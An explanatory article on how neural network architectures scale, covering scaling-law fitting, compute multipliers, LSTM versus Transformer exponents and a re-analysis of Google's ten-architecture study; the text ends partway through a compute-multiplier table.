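# Do different neural network architectures scale differently? Evidence from loss, perplexity and downstream performance

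## How scaling laws are measured and how two architectures are compared

A neural scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a neural network's prediction error falls as the network gets larger and is trained on more data with more computation. Developers of large language models rely on these formulas because they can usually afford only one attempt at a very large model and must choose its size and training data from the results of small ones. Nearly all the well-known scaling laws describe the Transformer, in which every position in a text can draw directly on every earlier position through an operation called attention. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) that language modellers favoured before the Transformer arrived in 2017, instead process a text in order and carry forward a memory of fixed size.

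The design of a network is its architecture, and models that share a design but differ in size form an architecture family. Families differ in their inductive bias, the assumptions about data built into a design before training. Convolutional image networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, and recurrent networks on the assumption that a fixed-size summary of the past is enough. A network doesn't have to learn a correct built-in assumption from examples, but it is less clear how this advantage changes as models grow. It could stay the same, compound, or shrink as a network with weaker assumptions sees enough data to learn what the other had built in. Finding out requires a common measure of error, a formula for how error declines, and a way to express the gap between two error curves.

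### Loss and perplexity

Language models learn by predicting the next token. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. The loss is the average penalty over a large sample of text, measured in nats.

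Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so it expresses the same quantity on another scale. In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer with 217 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and measured a loss of 2.9035 nats on text it had not seen. Since e^2.9035 = 18.24, the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. A loss difference of 0.01 nats changes perplexity by about 1%, and many of the gaps between architectures are about that size.

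### The Chinchilla law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of Transformers followed a power law in model size: each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Their formula had no floor, although they expected the curve to flatten before it reached zero. The form that most later work uses comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 Transformers of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens and fitted

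L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the unpredictability of text itself. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow, and the coefficients A and B set their scale.

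The law takes its name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the same group trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and re-estimated the constants as E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla, these values imply a loss of 1.974 nats, of which 1.817 is the floor, 0.082 comes from limited model size and 0.075 from limited data. Another architecture with the same floor could therefore lower the loss at that scale by at most about 0.16 nats.

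Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of six by counting the operations needed for each token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. For Chinchilla, C is about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

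A fixed budget therefore forces a choice between a bigger model and more text. Training is compute-optimal when the split between the two gives the lowest loss for the compute spent. To locate that split, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and looked for the bottom of the valley when they plotted loss against size. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and the usual rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Once a family follows its own best split at every budget, its loss depends on compute alone:

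L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

This A is a new coefficient, and γ is the scaling exponent for compute. If the Chinchilla law holds, minimising the loss at a fixed 6ND gives γ = αβ/(α + β). The reducible loss, L − E, is the part of the loss above the floor, and it falls along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The exponent γ is the steepness of that line, and changing A moves the line up or down without changing its steepness.

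Theorists disagree about what determines γ, but measured values are small, so loss falls slowly as compute grows. With γ = 0.10, halving the reducible loss takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the compute. The straight line also describes only the measured range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, advises treating it as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes.

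### The compute multiplier

A gap in nats is hard to interpret, because closing the same 0.02 nats takes far more compute near the floor, where the curve is flat, than far above it. Researchers therefore convert the gap into compute. The compute multiplier of design B over design A is the compute A needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute B needs to reach the same loss. A multiplier of 1.25 means A needs 25% more compute than B. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, express the multiplier as a function of the baseline A's compute, a convention also used below. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, call nearly the same quantity a compute-equivalent gain. They treat it as a function of compute because a single number cannot describe a gap between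 two curves that changes with compute.

There are two common ways to calculate the compute gain. One is to fit L(C) for both designs and solve for compute. The other is to interpolate between measured runs. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares training algorithms, joins neighbouring compute-optimal runs with straight lines and reads off the compute at which the baseline reaches the rival's loss. Karypis and colleagues do the same but plot loss against the logarithm of compute, because their runs are roughly tenfold apart and a straight line through raw compute would pass above the true curve and exaggerate the gain.

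Comparing two architectures at several sizes can give three results. If the curves are parallel, the exponents are equal and only the coefficients differ, so the multiplier is the same at every scale. If the curves diverge, one family has the larger exponent and its multiplier keeps growing, which is a scale-dependent gain. If the curves converge and perhaps cross, the family that leads at small sizes has the flatter slope.

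Karypis and colleagues found mild convergence when they let a Transformer learn the numbers that encode word position, which designers normally fix by hand. The multiplier over the ordinary version fell from about 1.07 at 52 million parameters to about 1.03 at 2.5 billion. Parallel curves are easy to mistake for converging ones, because the gap between them in nats shrinks as both approach the floor, even though the multiplier stays constant.

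### A worked example

Suppose a baseline has γ = 0.10, a realistic value given that Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for their own small Transformers. If the coefficients apply at a reference point of 10^18 FLOPs, the baseline's reducible loss is A·(C/10^18)^(−0.10).

In the first case, a rival has a coefficient 5% lower than the baseline's and the same exponent. The two reach equal loss when 0.95 × (rival's compute)^(−0.10) equals (baseline's compute)^(−0.10), so the baseline needs 0.95^(−10), or about 1.67, times as much compute as the rival. This multiplier is the same at every compute budget.

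A second rival has the same loss as the baseline at 10^18 FLOPs but a 5% better exponent, 0.105. By 10^24 FLOPs, the baseline has had a million times more compute, and its reducible loss has fallen by a factor of 10^0.6. The rival gets the same reduction from 10^(0.6/0.105), or 10^5.71, times its starting compute, so its compute multiplier is 10^0.29, or about 1.9. A third rival has the 5% lower coefficient but a slightly worse exponent, 0.095.

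| Baseline's compute (FLOPs) | Coefficient 5% lower | Exponent 0.105 | Coefficient 5% lower, exponent 0.095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.72 |
| 10^20 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| 10^22 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.06 |
| 10^24 | 1.67 | 1.93 | 0.83 |

The design with the better exponent does not overtake the one with the better coefficient until about 5 × 10^22 FLOPs. A laboratory that stopped at 10^20 FLOPs would also rank the third design above the second, and at 10^24 the third design needs more compute than the baseline it beat at smaller scales. A larger slope difference, giving an exponent of 0.12, would produce a multiplier of 10 at 10^24 FLOPs, and Gundlach and colleagues report evidence of a substantial slope gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

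### Why small slope differences are hard to see

Suppose the reducible loss in the example is 1 nat at 10^18 FLOPs. After a hundredfold increase in compute, the baseline's loss is 0.631 and that of the design with the better exponent is 0.617, a gap of 0.014 nats. Random variation alone would not hide this gap. When Karypis and colleagues repeated their 217-million-parameter runs with different random starting points and data orders, the losses had a standard deviation of at most about 0.002 nats. But a slope comparison must distinguish a growing gap from a constant one, and several other errors are large enough to obscure the difference.

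One of them is the floor, or irreducible loss. Karypis and colleagues found that any value between 0.3 and 1.0 fitted their five baseline models to within 0.006 nats. Across that range the fitted exponent moved from 0.050 to 0.069, and the implied multiplier at the largest size ran from 0.98 to 1.12. A multiplier of 0.98 would mean that the apparently better model was slightly worse. Besiroglu and colleagues traced errors in the original Chinchilla fit partly to an optimizer that stopped too early. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Correcting the constants raises the implied γ from about 0.155 to about 0.178, a 15% change in slope from largely the same experiments and three times the difference in the example.

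*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that curves that fit the same runs about equally well can make very different predictions. On a synthetic set of runs, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible differed 74.6-fold in the compute they predicted for a given loss, at 300 times the largest compute in the data. On four real sets of runs from earlier studies, curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard procedure differed by factors of 14 to 146. A close fit within the measured range also does not guarantee accurate predictions outside it. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla law explained more than 99% of the variation within one grid of runs, but its average error far outside the grid was 5.17%, compared with 0.70% for a law with an added coupling term.

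These results concern forecasts for a single family. Comparing two families is somewhat safer, because both curves can be fitted with the same floor, so that an error in the floor affects both. When Karypis and colleagues fitted three closely related Transformers with one common floor, the floor remained uncertain but the exponents agreed to within 0.5%. It is doubtful that errors cancel as well between a Transformer and a very different design, since a power law may fit one better than the other.

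### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test needs several model sizes, data varied separately from size, tuning for each architecture, the same tokenizer and text, and an accurate count of operations. Several sizes are needed because a comparison at a single size gives one multiplier and no information about slope. Few studies meet all five requirements. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 13 trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

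Varying the amount of data independently of model size helps separate the two penalties in the Chinchilla formula. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, then D = 20N, and the two penalties rise and fall together. When α and β are also nearly equal, which is common, the runs can determine only the combined penalty. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* by training about 1,900 small models. Fits to runs with varied tokens per parameter predicted unseen runs better in 97.3% of comparisons.

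Using a borrowed tokens-per-parameter ratio can also put one architecture at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues found that their standard Transformer did best with 5 tokens per parameter, while variants that gained layers during training did best with 7 or 8. Researchers can estimate the best ratio by fitting a parabola to each loss valley, but *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) documents systematic biases in this method. It relies on an approximation that suits roughly symmetric valleys, and a new architecture's valleys may not be symmetric.

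Unequal tuning can favour either architecture. Researchers who propose a design have reason to tune it more carefully than the baseline. But researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, have published very little on how to scale LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap they found. The effect of tuning is large enough to change a conclusion. Chen and colleagues used the plain Transformer's settings to train a version with one added normalising step. Its loss rose by 0.0078 nats at one size, and its advantage in exponent vanished.

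Architectures must be compared on the same text with the same tokenizer because loss is measured per token. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. Kaplan and colleagues noted that their coefficients had no fundamental meaning because they depended on the tokenizer. Exponents are also hard to compare between studies. Gundlach and colleagues compared their exponent of 0.093 with the 0.154 found by Hoffmann and colleagues, who used a different tokenizer and different data.

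Comparisons of architectures most easily go wrong in counting operations, because C = 6ND leaves out the operations for attention, which grow with context length, the length of text the model reads at once. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, attention increases the count by a fraction of about (context length)/(12 × width), where width is the size of the vector that represents each token. For a model 1,024 wide that reads 8,192 tokens, the increase is two thirds. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared Transformers with a recurrent design whose operations per token do not increase with context length. They counted each design's operations exactly instead of using 6ND, which would have erased the difference they wanted to study.

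Studies also count parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the disagreement between the two studies to that choice. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Pearce and Song's analysis, including the table raised the fitted exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366. Fifteen of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed do not explain how they counted either parameters or FLOPs.

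## LSTMs against Transformers

The fixed-size memory that an LSTM carries through a text consists of two vectors, a cell state c and a hidden state h. At each token the network calculates candidate new content z and two gates, f and i, whose values lie between 0 and 1. It then updates the cell state component by component:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · z_t

The gate f sets how much of each old value the cell state keeps, and the gate i sets how much new content goes into it. A third gate sets how much of the cell state passes into h, which the network uses to predict the next token. Since the cell state and h stay the same size however long the text is, the network has to discard most of what it reads.

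In each layer, a Transformer keeps two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token in its context. For each new token, it compares a third vector with all the stored keys and averages the values, weighted by how well their keys match. Even small Transformers therefore store far more than LSTMs do. The widest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained carries 768 numbers from one token to the next, while their largest Transformer, with 16 layers of width 256, holds about a million by the 128th token.

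LSTMs also differ from Transformers in how they train. An LSTM learns by backpropagation through time, which sends an error signal back through every intermediate step. Repeated multiplication can shrink the signal to nothing or make it blow up. In a Transformer, attention gives the signal a direct route between any two tokens. An LSTM must take its steps in order, which leaves parallel hardware partly idle. This takes more time but not more operations, so it doesn't show up in a comparison by FLOPs.

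LSTMs and Transformers could plausibly have different scaling slopes. A small model can't make much use of a detail from 500 tokens ago, so it loses little by keeping only a short summary of the past. A large model could use that detail, but an LSTM may already have discarded it.

### Early comparisons

The first large study of the question found no difference in slope, but it included no Transformers. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) trained word-level language models on 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word corpus and searched for the best model size at each amount of data. It compared two-layer and four-layer LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, whose recurrent step is quite different. The loss of all three fell as a power of the amount of data, with almost exactly the same exponent, 0.0656. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% worse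 throughout. The researchers concluded that a better architecture shifts the curve down without making it steeper.

That exponent describes data, though, and architectures with the same slope in data can have different slopes in compute. Hestness and colleagues also found that the size of the best four-layer LSTM grew as the 0.78 power of the data, compared with 0.69 for the other two designs. If compute is proportional to model size times data, the compute exponents are 0.0656/1.78, or 0.037, and 0.0656/1.69, or 0.039. This 5% gap is only suggestive, because the growth rates were uncertain by about 5%.

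Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers on the same text and with the same 1,024-token context. At equal parameter counts, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did but fell behind on later ones, as one would expect if the LSTMs' fixed-size memory were the problem. They also found that a Transformer's loss falls as a power of a token's position in the context, with a larger exponent for larger models. Larger Transformers therefore gain more from additional context, which is where LSTMs do badly. Kaplan and colleagues plotted the comparison against parameters and gave no exponent for the LSTMs, so their result suggests a difference in slope but does not measure it.

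The first measured difference in how LSTMs and Transformers scale with compute came from speech. Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, trained both architectures on up to 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict short stretches of audio. They measured error as the average absolute difference between predicted and actual sound features, so the values aren't in nats. The compute exponent was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, and the same error floor of 0.306 fitted both. Halving the error above that floor therefore takes about 64 times the compute for an LSTM and 34 times for a Transformer.

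The LSTMs were nonetheless better at small sizes, so the curves converge and should eventually cross. If two architectures have the same irreducible loss, setting their losses equal shows that the compute multiplier grows as C^(1 − γ_L/γ_T), where C is the LSTM's compute and γ_L and γ_T are the exponents of the LSTM and the Transformer. For the speech models, the multiplier grows by a factor of about 1.4 with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Droppo and Elibol stopped all runs after 300,000 updates and describe one learning-rate schedule for both architectures, so some of the gap could come from tuning.

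### The measurement on text

Gundlach and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment on language, with more careful tuning. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a corpus of web pages, in sequences of 128 tokens. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, more than the usual 20, so that no run would stop before it reached its most efficient point.

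The researchers fitted the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, separately for each family. They tried eight rates at each of 11 model widths on 5% of the full token budget, estimated the best rate at each width, and fitted a power law from model size to best rate. Then, for each family, they took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOPs upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes.

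The modern Transformer had an exponent of 0.093, an older Transformer recipe 0.089 and the LSTM 0.067. The older recipe reversed four changes that developers have adopted since 2017, in the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word position and the learning-rate schedule. By the formula above, the modern Transformer's advantage over the older recipe grows about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, and its advantage over the LSTM grows 90%. Replacing recurrence with attention changed the exponent far more than several years of refinements to the Transformer did.

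The measured gap in compute widens as the loss falls, though both comparisons are between weak models. To reach a loss 3.4 nats above the floor (5.3 nats in total, a perplexity of 200), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. At 2.5 nats above the floor (4.4 nats in total, a perplexity of about 81), it needed 29 times as much.

### How far the fits reach

The multiplier at any amount of compute can be calculated from the fitted curves. With C as compute in FLOPs, the reducible loss is 39.7·C^(−0.067) for the LSTM and 86.2·C^(−0.093) for the Transformer. At 10^16 FLOPs the LSTM's reducible loss is 3.36. The Transformer reaches the same loss with 1.4 × 10^15 FLOPs, so the multiplier is about 7. The last row below uses 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute for a notable model in 2023.

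| LSTM's compute (FLOPs) | LSTM's loss above the floor | Transformer compute for the same loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 2.47 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.81 | 1.1 × 10^18 | 94 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.31 | 3.6 × 10^19 | 365 |

Only the top of this table is based on data. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOPs and the largest Transformer run about 2 × 10^17. The LSTM data therefore span roughly one order of magnitude in compute, and the bottom row extrapolates the fitted line over five more. Even the 29-fold figure probably involves some extrapolation, since the fitted LSTM curve comes within 2.5 nats of the floor only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs.

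The extrapolation doesn't do very well when checked on the Transformer's own line. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the line predicts a total loss of about 2.66 nats, while the Chinchilla law, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated, gives about 2.12. The text and the tokenizer differ, so the two numbers needn't agree exactly, but a likely reason for much of the gap is that the small Transformers read only 128 tokens at a time. Nobody would use 10^22 FLOPs to train a model with so short a context, so the 365 compares two models that no one would build.

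The multiplier also depends on which architecture's budget is held fixed. If the Transformer spends 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the same two lines imply that an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much. This choice changes the multiplier tenfold because the slopes differ. The paper defines its multiplier at the older design's budget, as in the table, but its published extrapolations to 2023 are larger than that definition would give and look closer to what fixing the newer design's budget would give.

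Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the exponents matter by widening and narrowing the gap between them by 25%. Their main estimate is a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency at the 2023 budget, which includes improvements other than the move away from LSTMs. When they kept the loss at 10^16 FLOPs as measured and changed the slope of the line around that point, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the fitted coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test is too harsh, because it also changes the predicted losses at sizes where they have measurements. Applying the first test to the 365-fold gain from replacing LSTMs alone gives a range of roughly 140 to 980. So if the true gap in exponents is within 25% of the measured one, the multiplier at frontier budgets is in the hundreds, but it's hard to be more precise.

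### Whether the LSTM was at its best

The published error bars on the exponents are at most 0.001, but they only measure how closely the points fit the line. Many of those points aren't independent because they come from the same training runs. Gundlach and colleagues expect the larger errors to come from tuning, the choice of floor and the data. Varying the floor between 1.6 and 2.2 had relatively little effect on the exponents, so tuning is the main remaining concern.

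One of their experiments shows how much a single setting can matter. They took most of the LSTM's settings from Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, who had published a strong recipe for small LSTMs in 2017. It included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to prevent it from memorising a small dataset. Removing dropout from a 64-wide LSTM trained on web text lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to about eight times the compute, as much as the entire gap to the Transformer at the 3.4 threshold. The researchers fixed this setting, but others may also be poorly chosen, and it matters whether correcting them would shift the LSTM's curve or steepen it.

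The Transformer's exponent can be checked against outside work by Porian and colleagues (2024), who found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 with the same tokenizer and slightly different data. No such check exists for the LSTM's exponent on text.

The LSTMs in the main comparison have one layer at every width, while the Transformers gain layers as they widen. One layer seems to be the right choice at these sizes. Gundlach and colleagues also tested two-layer LSTMs, which were worse at every size and had a lower exponent. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs for speech do best with about one layer for every 256 units of width, which gives one or two layers at the widths in the comparison but ten at a width of 2,560. The speech results therefore suggest that a one-layer LSTM is the wrong design to extend to 10^22 FLOPs.

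The parameter counts also support this. The widest LSTM has 20.5 million parameters, of which 19.3 million are in its token table (50,257 vectors of 384 numbers each) and only 1.2 million are in the recurrent layer. In the largest Transformer, the attention and feed-forward layers hold about 16 million of 29 million parameters. The measured LSTM slope therefore mostly shows the effect of widening the token table. The recurrent layer's parameters grow with the square of the width, while the table's grow in proportion to it, but the recurrent layer doesn't become larger than the table until a width of about 6,300. The slope would probably change as that happens, though it isn't clear whether it would become steeper or shallower.

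The 128-token sequences probably favoured the LSTM, because they leave little distant context for it to forget, and Kaplan and colleagues found LSTMs competitive early in the context. Longer sequences would likely have widened the gap with the Transformer. However, the researchers cut the LSTM's error signal after every 32 steps, a standard way to save computation called truncated backpropagation. The LSTM can still carry information further than 32 tokens, but it is not directly trained to do so.

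### Is the handicap in the design or in the training?

If the LSTM falls behind because error signals fade as they travel back through the sequence, a better training method could close the gap without changing the network. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) proposes one. A Transformer compresses the past into a memory of fixed size, and a second Transformer predicts the coming text from this memory, so that the memory retains what is useful for prediction. The recurrent network then only has to learn to produce the next memory from the current memory and the next token. No error signal has to cross the sequence step by step, and all the steps can run in parallel. In a short second phase, the recurrent network runs on its own memories, so that it learns to correct the small errors that would otherwise build up.

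Both phases are necessary. On TinyStories, a set of simple stories split into characters, the recurrent network reached a test loss of 2.5 with the first phase alone, 2.0 with the second alone, and 0.5 with both.

The comparison with backpropagation through time came out differently for images and text. On handwritten digits, presented as sequences of 784 pixels, the new method took less time and fewer total FLOPs to reach a given loss. This task requires the network to connect pixels hundreds of steps apart, and fading error signals do seem to be the obstacle. On TinyStories, the new method was faster but used roughly the same total FLOPs. Since the gap between LSTMs and Transformers is a gap in FLOPs, the TinyStories result suggests that better error signals alone wouldn't do much to close it on text, at least when the text is short and simple.

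The same experiments give some evidence that the LSTM's design is at fault. The new method failed on ordinary stacked LSTMs but succeeded on networks that used LSTM-style gates around a much more powerful update. To find out why, the researchers weakened a recurrent network that the method could train. In one version, each part of the memory could draw only on the parts below it, as in a stacked LSTM. In another, the update had just one layer. The method failed on both. This is evidence that the LSTM's memory is poorly suited to this method, whose memories come from a Transformer without these restrictions, but not necessarily that it is a poor design in general.

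In a further experiment, the compressing Transformer needed more compute to reach the same loss when its memory was smaller. If this holds for recurrent networks too, a fixed-size memory requires extra FLOPs regardless of the training method. The language experiments in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* didn't include an ordinary Transformer with access to the whole past, so it is unknown how many extra FLOPs are needed.

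*ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about scale. It keeps the usual error signals and removes only the need to take steps in order. The method treats the memories at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations, starts from a guess, and improves it with Newton's method, which solves a simplified linear version of the system in each round. The linear version splits into pieces that hardware can process in parallel. Three rounds were enough for the networks tested, and the calculation ran up to 665 times faster than the step-by-step version. The method uses extra operations, so it saves time but not FLOPs.

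With this method, Danieli and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models built on LSTM cells and reached perplexities comparable to those of Transformers of similar size. That is hard to reconcile with the bottom row of the table. On the fitted Transformer curve, a design that needs 365 times the compute has a reducible loss about 70% higher when given the same compute, which would be difficult to call comparable. The cells differed from classical LSTM cells because the researchers had simplified their internal connections to limit the compute needed for the parallel calculation. Comparable perplexity at a similar size also doesn't establish an equal slope. But it does suggest that the several-hundredfold penalty is specific to the one-layer LSTM of 2017 and its training recipe, rather than common to all recurrent networks.

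## Google's study of ten architectures

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the Transformer besides the LSTM, but they usually test each at a single size. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) was the first broad comparison across sizes. The Google team pretrained more than 100 models and fine-tuned them on language tasks to see which designs keep improving as they grow. The paper gives the range as 15 million to 40 billion parameters, but the largest model in its results has 29.6 billion. It gives the number of architectures as ten, but its results cover twelve.

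### The designs

The baseline follows T5, a Google Transformer in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder generates the output while attending to what the encoder produced. Within the encoder, every input token can attend to every other.

Several of the alternatives keep most of the standard Transformer's design. The GLU-Transformer uses gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two transformed copies of their input together. The MoS-Transformer (mixture of softmaxes) averages several probability distributions over the vocabulary instead of computing one. An automated search produced the Evolved Transformer, which mixes attention with convolutions. The Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, in which each layer stores at least 32 feed-forward networks and sends each token to one of them, so the model has far more parameters than a standard Transformer that uses similar compute.

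Two designs reuse parameters. The Universal Transformer applies the same layer repeatedly, and ALBERT shares one set of weights among all its layers. In this study, ALBERT's encoder and decoder shared weights too.

The Performer makes attention cheaper. Ordinary attention compares every pair of tokens, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. The Performer passes each query q and key k through a function φ and computes

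output = φ(q)·[Σ φ(k_j)v_jᵀ] / φ(q)·[Σ φ(k_j)]

where v_j is the value stored for token j. Neither sum depends on q, so the model can compute both once and reuse them for every token, and the cost grows only in proportion to length. *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (2020) introduced the design with a φ that closely approximates ordinary attention. Tay and colleagues chose a simpler φ, based on the ReLU function, that doesn't aim at this.

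The Funnel Transformer keeps ordinary attention but shortens the sequence as it moves up the encoder, so later layers have fewer positions to process. Lightweight convolutions (LConv) drop self-attention and give each position a weighted average of its neighbours, using the same weights at every position. Dynamic convolutions (DConv) calculate those weights from the token at each position. The MLP-Mixer, originally an image model, combines all positions using weights that don't depend on the text. The Funnel and Mixer models changed only the encoder and kept an ordinary Transformer decoder.

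### Training and testing

Some of these designs can't generate text from left to right, so the researchers used span corruption instead of next-token prediction. Span corruption was the objective in the original T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). It removes 15% of the tokens, replaces each missing stretch with a placeholder, and trains the model to write the missing stretches. For example, it might remove "for inviting" and "last" from "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week".

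Perplexity in this study therefore measures how well a model fills gaps when it can see the text on both sides. The largest ordinary Transformer reached 1.49 nats, below the Chinchilla law's floor of 1.817 nats for next-token prediction, but the two numbers aren't comparable because they come from different tasks. The study's slopes aren't comparable with the LSTM results either.

Every model trained for 2^19 steps on C4, the same web corpus that Gundlach and colleagues used. At about 65,536 tokens a step, that is roughly 34 billion tokens. Fine-tuning took another 100,000 steps on a mixture of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD, a set of questions about text passages.

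### The published slopes

Tay and colleagues plotted log-perplexity (the loss in nats) against the FLOPs of one forward pass and fitted a straight line to each family. Since all the models trained for the same number of steps, these FLOPs are proportional to training compute. The first two columns below give the published slopes. The third gives the slope of a least-squares line through each family's main results, with loss plotted against the base-10 logarithm of FLOPs. Its unit is nats per tenfold increase in compute.

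| Design | Published slope, perplexity | Published slope, task accuracy | Refitted slope, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Universal Transformer | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| GLU-Transformer | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Funnel Transformer | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Evolved Transformer | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| MoS-Transformer | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| LConv | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
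| MLP-Mixer | 0.32 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Performer | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| ALBERT | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.17 |

The paper claims that the ordinary Transformer scales best, even though other designs beat it at particular sizes. The Transformer does have the highest published slope. The refit reproduces its slope of 0.54 but gives different values for several rivals, and the Universal and Funnel Transformers end up with higher slopes than the Transformer. The published fits may include extra models in which the researchers varied only depth or width, but that wouldn't explain why the Mixer's slope changes from 0.32 to 0.46, because the Mixer had no such extras. The paper doesn't explain its fitting procedure, which is a common omission. Li and colleagues found a description of the curve fitting in only 28 of the 51 scaling papers they surveyed.

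Neither set of slopes measures the scaling exponent γ, because no one subtracted a loss floor before fitting. The loss curves also bend, so the slope of a straight line fitted to four or five points depends heavily on the smallest model included. The Transformer improves by 0.93 nats per tenfold increase in compute between its Tiny and Small sizes, but by only 0.29 between Base and Large. The Mixer family has no Tiny model, and when the Transformer's Tiny model is left out, its slope drops to 0.41, below the Mixer's 0.46. A poor design can also have a steep slope because it starts far above the floor.

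The Switch Transformer's low slope is due to its largest version, which has 29.6 billion parameters but a worse loss than the 3.9-billion-parameter version. Tay and colleagues warn in a footnote that they scaled the largest version badly and that readers should take its data point "with a pinch of salt". Leaving it out raises the refitted slope from 0.36 to 0.50.

The ranking also changes if parameters replace FLOPs on the horizontal axis. The Universal Transformer then has a better published slope than the Transformer, 0.56 against 0.47, because reusing a layer adds compute but no parameters. The comparison is still uneven, because repeating the layer more often didn't help, so the researchers enlarged the biggest Universal Transformer by widening its feed-forward layer more than tenfold.

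### The gap in compute at each size

Compute multipliers avoid most of these problems because they compare each model with the Transformer at the same loss. The values in the table below come from interpolating between the Transformer's published results, using loss against the logarithm of FLOPs. A value of 0.15 means the Transformer reaches the same loss with 15% of the compute. The published losses have only two decimals, so each value could be off by about 10%.

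| Design | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 1.62 | 1.82 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| GLU-Transformer | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.27 | 1.04 |
| MoS-Transformer | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.27 | – |
| Funnel Transformer | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
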